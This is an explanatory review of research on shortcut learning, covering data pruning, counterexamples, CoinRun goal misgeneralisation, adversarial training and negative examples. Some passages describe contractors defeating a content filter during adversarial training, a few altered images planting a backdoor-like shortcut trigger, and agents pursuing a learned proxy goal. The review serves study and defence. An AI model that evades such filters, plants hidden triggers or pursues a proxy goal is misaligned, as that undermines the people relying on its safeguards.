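Removing hard examples can also stop a network from relying on a shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class (0.2% of the training set) and the same line through every test picture of another class. The network misclassified almost none of these test pictures as the first class when the 100 training pictures were the easiest of their class, but up to nearly all of them when the training pictures were the hardest.

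In both cases, the network used the line early in training. With easy pictures, it later learned to recognise the object itself, which left little error for the line to reduce. With hard pictures, using the line remained the quickest way to reduce the loss.

The effect also appeared with a more natural shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier of men and women on CelebA portraits in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing a few of the hardest portraits of men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. It hardly affected overall accuracy, so these portraits were redundant by the usual test. Removing up to 97% of the easiest portraits of men with glasses brought no improvement.

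Examples with a high difficulty score can support a shortcut, like an image of a man with glasses, or contradict one, like an image of a cow on sand. The strength of the shortcut determines which kind a developer removes by discarding the hardest examples. When the shortcut is weak, as with the glasses, examples with the shortcut feature occur at every level of difficulty. Discarding the hardest examples in each class then removes the harmful ones, even if the developer doesn't know what the shortcut is.

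A strong shortcut changes which examples rank as hardest. In Waterbirds, even a barely visible waterbird is easy for the network if it is over water, so the hardest pictures are mostly those where the background doesn't match the bird. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove hard examples only where the shortcut held. On Waterbirds, they also balanced the two classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.1% on MultiNLI. The examples removed from Waterbirds were therefore not redundant, since they had helped the model use a background that was usually right.

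An earlier method, *Better than Balancing*, estimates how much each training example contributes to the model's reliance on a shortcut and removes those that contribute most. This addresses the problem more directly than a difficulty score does, because it accounts for whether an example increases or decreases that reliance.

It is hard to say which method is best in general. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one dataset did poorly on another, and it recommends choosing a method by its results on the dataset most like the problem at hand. The good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on any other shortcut.

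### Pruning whole classes

Pruning can cause problems even when the data contain no shortcut. Dynamic Uncertainty, one of the methods Vysogorets and colleagues tested, keeps the examples on which the model's confidence varies most during training. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, it removed every example of some classes. Models trained on the remaining examples still had some of the best average scores, apparently because the method traded accuracy on the hardest classes for accuracy on the rest.

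Their own method, DRoP, sets the number of examples to keep from each class in proportion to the class's error rate, then chooses them at random. Suppose two classes have 5,000 examples each, with error rates of 10% and 30%. To keep half the data, DRoP keeps 1,250 examples of the first class and 3,750 of the second. Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Choosing at random within classes generally worked better than choosing the hardest examples.

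*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) describes a more recent method that chooses a new subset before every pass through the data. Each class's share is proportional to the square root of its size times its total loss, and examples with a high loss are more likely to be chosen. On iNaturalist, a very unbalanced set of wildlife photographs, RCAP used a tenth of the data per pass and reached 68.5% on the worst group, compared with 69.7% for training on everything. Training on random tenths drawn without replacement reached 0.7%.

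In the same experiments, TDDS, which fixes its subset before training, kept half of ImageNet and scored 78.8% on average but 0% on the worst class. Class quotas did not always prevent this. DRoP, which uses them, also scored 0% on the worst ImageNet class (Hassan and colleagues tested it under its earlier name, MetriQ).

RCAP's groups appear to be whole classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, so its results on Waterbirds provide little evidence about the background shortcut. RCAP can also skip an example on one pass and use it on the next, so its success shows that a model needn't see every example on every pass, but not that the skipped examples could be deleted.

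### Near-duplicates, easy examples and rare examples

Removing near-duplicates of an ordinary picture hardly matters, but removing copies of a rare one may leave it with too little weight for the model to learn it before training ends. The larger danger is that a filter will remove a counterexample as a duplicate. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings and opposite labels. Du and colleagues show mathematically that distances between embeddings of this kind don't depend on the labels, while distances between gradients do. A developer could reduce the risk by never treating two examples with different labels as duplicates.

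Easy examples are redundant because the model can predict their labels from the rest of the data, even when they don't closely resemble one another. If too much of the rest is also removed, the model can no longer do this. In Freese and Theunissen's experiments, choosing examples by difficulty beat choosing them at random by only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at moderate levels of pruning, and by less on MNIST and an artificial dataset. When they kept only a tiny part of the data, random choice worked better, and even the easiest examples made a better training set than the hardest.

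An example's value depends on which other examples are present. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, either is redundant while the other remains, but removing both can lose information. The same is true of a thousand ordinary examples of cows. Scores of each example's value, if computed only once on the full dataset, therefore become less reliable as more examples are removed.

Rare examples can look redundant just because the ordinary test contains few inputs like them, and the remaining data may not contain the same information. Keeping the examples with the highest difficulty scores often preserves these rare ones, but it also preserves mislabelled ones. When Freese and Theunissen corrupted 30% of the training labels, keeping the hardest examples made accuracy collapse. Accuracy improved when they discarded the hardest examples first. With EL2N scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10,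 this worked about as well as knowing which labels were wrong. These tests used artificial errors and measured in-distribution accuracy, so they don't show how many useful rare examples were removed with the errors.

### Two older studies that seem to disagree

In *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023) pruned three databases of calculated properties of crystals and other materials. They repeatedly trained a model on 80% of the remaining data, tested it on the other 20%, and removed the materials it predicted best. The shifted test consisted of materials that appeared only in later versions of the databases.

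On the new materials, models trained on 5–30% of the data, depending on the database, had only about 10% more error than models trained on all of it. The pruned sets also matched or beat random subsets of the same size. But even models trained on all the data predicted poorly on the new materials, with errors often more than three times as large as in-distribution errors, and in one case more than seven times. The discarded examples, mostly of common types of material, did little to reduce that gap.

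Newer and more varied data helped. Models trained on a heavily pruned set from the 2021 version of one database performed about as well on 2018 materials as models trained on a set ten times larger from the 2018 version, and far better on the 2021 test. That test was in-distribution for the 2021 training data, so the comparison shows that covering new materials helps, but not that models can predict unfamiliar ones.

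*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results from a filter called AFLite. The filter trains simple classifiers on small parts of the data and removes the examples that these classify easily, on the theory that such examples are most likely to contain shortcuts. For question answering, the researchers adapted it to remove examples that a model could answer from the passage without reading the question. In each task, the filter removed 90% of the examples. The first three rows below give accuracy before and after filtering.

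| Data | In-distribution | Shifted inputs | Compared under shift with a random subset of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 89.6 → 62.6 | 61.7 → 65.8 | Not reported |
| Question answering | 63.8 → 49.6 | 32.9 → 21.4 | Not reported |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4 → 95.3 | 46.0 → 33.7 | Slightly worse |
| Materials | Slightly more error | About 10% more error | As good or better |

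The removed examples were clearly not redundant, least of all in language inference, where in-distribution accuracy fell by 27 points without them. Average accuracy on ten shifted language inference tests rose, but all of the gain came from three tests of whether models rely on words shared by the two sentences, where accuracy rose by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points. The changes on the other seven added up to slightly less than zero. On one test of reliance on shared words, McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT varied so widely with the random seed that it would take many runs to establish gains of this size.

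For the digits, most of the loss may come from having less data. Gokhale and colleagues compared filtered and random subsets at several sizes, and models trained on the random subsets did only a little better under shift. There is no such comparison for question answering, so the 11.5-point loss there could be due to which examples were removed, how many were removed, or both.

The two studies are compatible if the materials databases contained mostly variants of common materials and the other study's filter removed examples that the models still needed. Both studies used older models, which limits how far their numbers apply to current systems. They still show that the same filter can help one task and hurt another, and that training on a pruned set can preserve performance under shift when that performance was already poor.

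Later work has not found a selection rule that is always best. In fine-tuning language models, Du and colleagues found that choosing difficult examples worked well when the developer could keep a lot of data. When training and test data differed substantially, choosing examples relevant to a validation set worked better. The second method requires some examples of the shifted inputs, which a developer preparing for unforeseen situations doesn't have.

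### Easy training data for hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that pretrained language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They used questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and measured difficulty in seven ways, including by school grade. Hard questions also cost more to label and have more wrong labels, so easy ones can be the better choice even for a developer who cares mainly about hard questions.

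A likely reason is that the model had already learned much of the necessary knowledge in earlier training, and the easy questions mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. This is promising for tasks that people can't label reliably. Counterexamples are still needed, because a shortcut and the intended rule may agree on a hard question. A counterexample can also be easy, such as a clear photograph of a cow on sand, which a person would have no trouble labelling.

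More recent evidence is less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, instead of by human judgements of difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty. The two studies measure difficulty differently, so they don't contradict each other directly, but the later one is a reason to keep questions of every difficulty in the training set.

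## Edge cases that separate a shortcut from the intended rule

In the cows and camels example, a single cow on sand was enough to make a support vector machine ignore the background. Real networks often need far more. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures show a bird over the wrong background, yet a network trained on the full set got only about 75% right in the group it did worst on. The intended rule also fits the mismatched pictures, so it is not obvious why the network doesn't learn it.

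Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on shortcuts, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, an animal's shape always gives the right label, a straight boundary separates the classes by shape alone, and the background has only two values. Linear classifiers still relied on the background, for two reasons they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

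### Geometric skew

A support vector machine uses the smallest weights that fit its training set. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Few pictures have an unusual background, so fitting only those by shape takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set that way. The machine therefore uses the background for the ordinary pictures and adds just enough weight on shape to classify the exceptions correctly.

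A small change to the toy classifier shows the effect. Suppose a camel's shape number ranges from 0.2 in an unclear picture to 1 in a clear one, and a cow's from −0.2 to −1. The background is +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The ordinary pictures include unclear animals, and the solution depends on the least clear camel on grass in the training set and its mirror image, a cow on sand.

| Least clear camel on grass in training | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Camels on grass that the model gets wrong |
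|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | 0.19 | 0.96 | All |
| 1 (clear) | 1.67 | 0.67 | Those with a shape number below 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.43 | Those below 0.15 |
| 0.2 (unclear) | 5 | 0 | None |

Adding one clear picture of a camel on grass to the training set corrects the model only for other fairly clear ones. A hundred equally clear pictures would do no more, because they all impose the same requirement. One picture with a shape number of 0.5 is enough to correct the model for every camel with a shape number from 0.2 to 1. One picture as unclear as the hardest ordinary picture removes the background from the solution.

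Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the unusual pictures by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the pictures by shape. With backgrounds of +1 and −1, the weight on the background is then between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, this weight is at least 0.8. Switching the background lowers a picture's score by twice the weight, so a picture that scored 1 now scores −0.6 or less, and the model gets it wrong. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

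The same applies to the marked cows on sand from the earlier example, since a model can easily use a distinctive mark to fit an exception. *Uncovering memorization effect in the presence of spurious correlations* (2025) also points to memorisation, reporting that removing memorised shortcut patterns during training can significantly affect performance on minority groups across various architectures.

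Geometric skew can also arise from a feature that looks harmless. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few tinted green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Tinting every test picture green lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the failure to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which was not visible in the pictures. Checking whether green pictures were more often cats would not have revealed this correlation.

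### Statistical skew

The second skew appears even when the best separating boundary ignores the background, because training stops before reaching that boundary. At the start, every example has about the same influence on the weights. If 99% of the pictures have the usual background, they push the background weight up and the other 1% push it down, for a net push of 98% of the maximum. Training then has to undo this, but the updates shrink as the loss falls.

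For datasets without geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution to the score, relative to shape's, falls no faster than 1/log t, where t is training time. The upper bound also contains the factor log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of pictures with the usual background. This factor is 0 when p is 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. This is why the earlier toy classifier took so long to learn from a single cow on sand.

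To isolate the effect in neural networks, they made two versions of every training image, one with an added feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then copied the matching versions until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Copies add no new points to separate, so they can't cause geometric skew. Networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the added feature, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. Copying ordinary examples can therefore do harm if the copies far outnumber the counterexamples.

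A developer can address statistical skew by training longer or by giving extra weight to existing counterexamples, but geometric skew requires new ones, including some as difficult as the hardest ordinary examples. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on easy tasks, where a model does not rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real tasks to fail in other ways as well.

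### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study shortcuts in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. Their agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

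They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When just 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. An agent that always ran right could fail on at most those 2,000 levels, so learning to seek the coin could raise its success rate in training by no more than 2 percentage points. By that measure the levels were nearly redundant, but they changed which goal the agent pursued.

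An agent that runs right often hits a randomly placed coin by accident, which makes raw success rates misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with random coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, because it kept running past coins, and in one level it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin behind it. (These rates are not comparable with Langosco and colleagues' own, which used a different baseline.)

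Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different training algorithm and widened the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. This is good evidence that counterexamples can help on inputs outside their range. But the counterexamples were common. The coin positions came in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels.

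Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps a small region makes the shortcut only slightly worse, because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese.

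It can also be unclear which shortcut an agent has learned. In CoinRun, "run right" and "go to the wall" both lead to the coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of its network that predicts future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to that value. A level with the coin in the middle contradicts both shortcuts, while a level with the coin just beyond a permeable wall would contradict only "go to the wall".

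Very few labels may be enough for a learner that keeps both rules as candidates. Armstrong and colleagues' company used a proprietary method to produce two candidate goals from 50 unrewarded levels with moved coins. One goal was to get the coin, and the other was to reach the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct goal by choosing between two pictures. After further training toward that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals. This resembles the case in learning theory where a single deployment label decides between two labellings. However, outsiders can't check how the method finds its candidates.

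### Counterexamples already in the data

A developer may not need to add counterexamples if the training data already contain some. Pretrained models such as BERT cope better with shifted inputs than models trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that this was because they were better at learning from a few counterexamples, not because they had read so much text that they could handle new patterns.

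MultiNLI is a set of 393,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. A model can do well on it by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first when they share most of their words. Only 727 pairs (0.2%) completely contradict this shortcut, because every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow. On HANS, a test made to expose the shortcut, a BERT model trained from scratch scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa model scored 77.1%.

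Tu and colleagues then removed pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and most pretrained models were close to chance after 6.4% of the training data was removed. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. If 6.4% refers to the whole training set, that is about 25,000 pairs, so the models' robustness did not depend on the 727 clearest counterexamples alone.

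A second experiment is closer to a test of redundancy. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the shortcut was to say yes if they contain the same words. The shifted test, PAWS, has pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The model was BERT, trained on related tasks at the same time. Each figure is an average over five runs.

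| Removed from 364,000 training pairs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| 228 random pairs | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| 228 counterexamples | 91.3% | 38.2% |

The 228 counterexamples made up 0.06% of the data and were redundant for ordinary accuracy, which did not visibly change when they were removed. But removing them lowered accuracy on PAWS, the shifted test set, by 6 percentage points more than removing random pairs did. The counterexamples were still far from sufficient, because the model did worse than guessing on PAWS even with all of them.

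Some patterns take more examples to learn than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but the models had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, while HANS sentences come from a few templates. The type of counterexample also mattered. Of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI, 85% belonged to one of the three types in HANS, and one RoBERTa model scored 88.5% on that type but only 70.0% and 63.9% on the other two.

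Statistical skew also appears in these experiments. BERT's accuracy on ordinary data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, but accuracy on the shifted tests kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

### When counterexamples lead to another shortcut

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, got much worse results in an artificial task. A small network, trained from scratch, read sequences of ten numbers and answered 1 or 0. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained the number 2. The intended rule was one of four:

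| Intended rule: answer 1 if… | Difficulty for the network |
|---|---|
| the number 1 appears anywhere | Very easy |
| the sequence begins with a repeated number | Harder |
| the first number equals the last | Harder still |
| two neighbouring numbers are equal | Hardest |

In the 200,000 original examples, the intended feature and the number 2 were both present or both absent. Jha and colleagues added zero to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two types, and trained 1,191 networks in all. One type had the 2 without the intended feature, with 0 as the answer, and the other had the intended feature without the 2, with 1 as the answer.

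Adding up to about 2,000 counterexamples of the second type (1% of the data) improved the networks' accuracy on new sequences of that type, but not on sequences with neither feature, where accuracy sometimes fell. This is consistent with the networks changing their rule from "no 2 means 0" to "no 2 means 1", which is still a rule about the number 2. Accuracy rose on every kind of sequence at once only with more counterexamples. A test containing only sequences like the added ones would have shown a gain from the start.

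Counterexamples of one type also did little to reduce errors on the other. Adding sequences with a stray 2 trained networks not to output 1 just because a 2 was present, but had no significant effect on whether they detected the intended feature when no 2 was present. This matters because one type is often much easier to produce. A program can generate sentence pairs that share words but have different meanings, whereas a person usually has to write pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first without sharing any words.

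The difficulty of the intended rule mattered most. With the very easy rule, networks learned the right associations even when sequences with both features outnumbered those with a stray 2 by 10,000 to one. With the hardest rule, they often failed to do so even with equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence. They stopped using the 2 but did not reliably use the repeated numbers unless the data also contained many counterexamples of the other type.

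These results are compatible with Tu and colleagues' if pretraining makes the intended rule easier to extract. Warstadt and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does, since RoBERTa models pretrained on more text needed fewer counterexamples. If so, a few edge cases are worth adding mainly when the model can already represent the intended distinction. Jha and colleagues suggest that improving a model's representations could help more than adding examples. However, their network had only about 13 million parameters, so the 1% threshold should not be applied to large language models.

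### Searching for failures instead of naming the shortcut

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. Adversarial training doesn't require that knowledge, because people or programs search for inputs that a model gets wrong, label them correctly and add them to its training data.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a story generator's filter on edge cases. The filter was a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Its original training set had 166,210 labelled passages. In three rounds, contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the contractors rewrote further passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers replaced 18,910 of the original passages with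 the new ones, so the training set stayed the same size.

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The new classifier performed about the same as the old one on ordinary text, but its failures took about twice as long to find. The researchers replaced passages instead of adding them, so extra data can't explain the improvement. However, the test on ordinary text could not have detected a moderate change in the rate of missed injuries, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

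The improvement was also limited. A contractor with the tool could still defeat the classifier in under half an hour, even though the new passages made up 11% of the training data, many times the share of counterexamples in the paraphrase experiment. The timed attacks were the same kinds as those in training, so the doubling may not apply to unfamiliar attacks. The remaining failures tended to be less serious, with more implied injuries and fewer direct ones.

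### Large language models

A large language model can learn a shortcut from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" The samples fitted both "ask about each unknown" and "ask at least one question". An eleventh dialogue, with no unknowns, would have distinguished between these rules.

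In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses, and DPO and KTO, which also use responses marked as bad. The table gives average accuracy across the three models, first with the shortcut in 10% of the data and then in 90%.

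| Task and planted shortcut | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text: the correct response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a text: the answer is always late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
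| Arithmetic: every answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

The small changes in accuracy for dates and words are weak evidence of robustness. A model that inserts a pointless date can still answer the question, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the shortcut from the intended rule. "No answer" is a better test, because a model that always gives it fails every question that has an answer. On that test, the unaffected examples mattered a great deal for supervised fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, a larger drop than in the smaller models.

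DPO was much less sensitive to the same data, though it also started from a lower score. Under supervised fine-tuning, accuracy was even higher when the arithmetic answers were restricted, and there is no established explanation for this. Shuieh and colleagues trained one model per combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They tested shares of only 10% and 90%, so the experiment can't show whether far fewer counterexamples would have been enough, and their Llama models date from 2024. The experiment does show that the effect of a shortcut still depends on the task and the training method in models hundreds or thousands of times larger than Jha and colleagues' network.

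### When a few examples plant a shortcut

A few examples may be able to correct a shortcut, but they can also create one. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a handful of training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how many times the network's estimated probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

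With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images were enough to raise this count significantly in all three datasets. Patterns spread across the whole image had more effect than small squares. Accuracy on normal test images barely changed, but it dropped significantly when every test image carried the pattern. Like useful edge cases, the altered images therefore affected accuracy mainly under shift, but they lowered it instead of raising it.

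One image can plant a shortcut, but correcting a shortcut can take hundreds of examples because the training set contains more evidence against the correction. No other training image contained the planted pattern, so nothing contradicted the association. A picture of a cow on sand, by contrast, has to offset thousands of pictures in which the background gives the right answer.

Edge cases can themselves teach a model a shortcut, because developers often produce them in one batch. If every two-tined fork in a training set lies on the same blue cloth and has the label "fork", a network may learn that blue cloth means fork. Neither ordinary tests nor a test on more forks from the same batch would reveal this. Edge cases from different sources are less likely to cause the problem if each source includes both labels.

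Yang and colleagues also found that penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs weakened planted shortcuts, while limiting the size of each training update did not. But penalising large weights also weakens the effect of helpful rare examples, as it did in the two-feature regression.

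## Negative examples

The term "negative example" covers at least four kinds of training data. One is an object outside the category, such as a spoon labelled "not a fork". A second is a near miss, which is a member of one category edited slightly so that it belongs to another. A third is an input that belongs to no category the model knows, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of cows and camels. A fourth, used for language models, is usually a wrong or undesirable response, which training may penalise or simply show to the model. Evidence that one kind helps is only weak evidence about the others.

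### Learning a category from its members alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that, for some families of categories, no learner can learn every category from members alone. In Gold's model, a learner sees examples one at a time and guesses a rule after each. The examples may come in any order, but every member of the category eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, after a finite number of wrong guesses, it reaches the correct rule and never changes it. Gold's categories were languages, whose members are sentences, but the argument also applies to categories of objects, such as forks.

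Suppose the possible rules are "a fork has at most one tine", "at most two tines" and so on without end, plus "a fork can have any number of tines". No learner can always find the correct rule from forks alone. If one could, it would eventually guess "at most one" when shown only one-tined forks, because that rule may be correct. A teacher could then add two-tined forks until it guessed "at most two", then three-tined forks, and so on. The teacher would show forks with every number of tines, so the correct rule would be "any number", but the learner would never stop changing its guess.

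If the teacher also shows labelled non-forks, a simple strategy works. The learner guesses "any number" until it sees a non-fork, then guesses a limit one below the fewest tines it has seen on a non-fork. Suppose the true limit is five and the learner has already seen a five-tined fork. A 14-tined rake labelled "not a fork" leaves nine possible limits, from five to 13, while a six-tined non-fork leaves only five. The most useful negative examples are therefore those just outside the boundary.

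The theorem allows for the worst possible order of examples. In a random sample, however, the absence of something is also evidence that it is rare. If 10% of forks had six or more tines, a random sample of 100 forks would have only about a 0.003% chance of including none. But if one fork in 10,000 had six or more, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none. Members alone can therefore show the range of common variation, and labelled non-members matter most for rare cases, which hardly affect in-distribution accuracy.

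Cognitive scientists have argued over what the theorem means for children. One argument is that if children hear only correct sentences, some innate ability must keep them from adopting too broad a grammar. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that the premise is also contentious, citing research that argues parents do give infants negative examples.

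A model that only has to produce members of a category has an easier task. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection of infinite languages, there is an algorithm that eventually produces only new, valid sentences after seeing only valid ones. By analogy, a fork designer could keep inventing three-tined forks without deciding whether six tines are too many. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this definition of success lets the algorithm leave out parts of the language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves that some trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable.

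Negative examples become necessary again when a model has to judge statements it did not produce. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a detector trained only on true statements typically can't identify false ones, but adding labelled false statements makes detection possible for every countable collection. The paper leaves open how many false statements a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels. All of these results assume unlimited data, so they don't show how much a few negative examples would help a real model.

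### Near misses made by editing

Huang and colleagues tested counterfactually augmented data, in which each sentence pair is edited as little as possible to change its correct label. In one pair, the first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. Since the rest of the pair stays the same, only the verb can explain the new label. An edited copy can therefore be a counterexample to many shortcuts at once, even if the editor hasn't thought of any of them.

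In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He show that these edits can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. The editor could have changed "two" to "three" instead of changing the verb. If every editor changes the verb, the number of children stays the same while the label changes, so the number looks as irrelevant as any shortcut.

A small version of their toy model shows the effect. Each example has three numerical signals, for the verb, the quantity and an irrelevant word that happens to accompany the label. Each signal averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Least squares sets the model's weights for the three signals. Each original example gets one edited copy, which moves a signal to the other label's average.

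| Training data | Weights on verb, quantity and irrelevant word | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy when the irrelevant word is random | Accuracy when it points to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| With copies that change the verb | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| With copies that change the verb and quantity | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

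Editing both useful signals, the verb and the quantity, removes the shortcut and keeps everything else. Editing only the verb also removes the shortcut, but the model stops using the quantity too. It then does better than with no edits if the irrelevant word starts pointing to the wrong label, but worse if the word becomes random. Joshi and He proved more generally that edits can increase the error if the edited features carry too little of the useful signal. With this many copies, the edits are not redundant, because they also lower accuracy on ordinary examples, where the shortcut was useful.

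Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited copies, and the baseline was trained on an unedited set of the same size. The table gives accuracy on edited pairs of each type, averaged over five runs.

| Edits in training | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantities changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
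|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on examples with replaced or inserted words made the model better at the same type of edit and usually worse at the others. After training on insertions, its accuracy on negation changes fell by 14 points. Training on examples with replaced phrases did less harm, probably because this broad type includes many of the changes found in the others.

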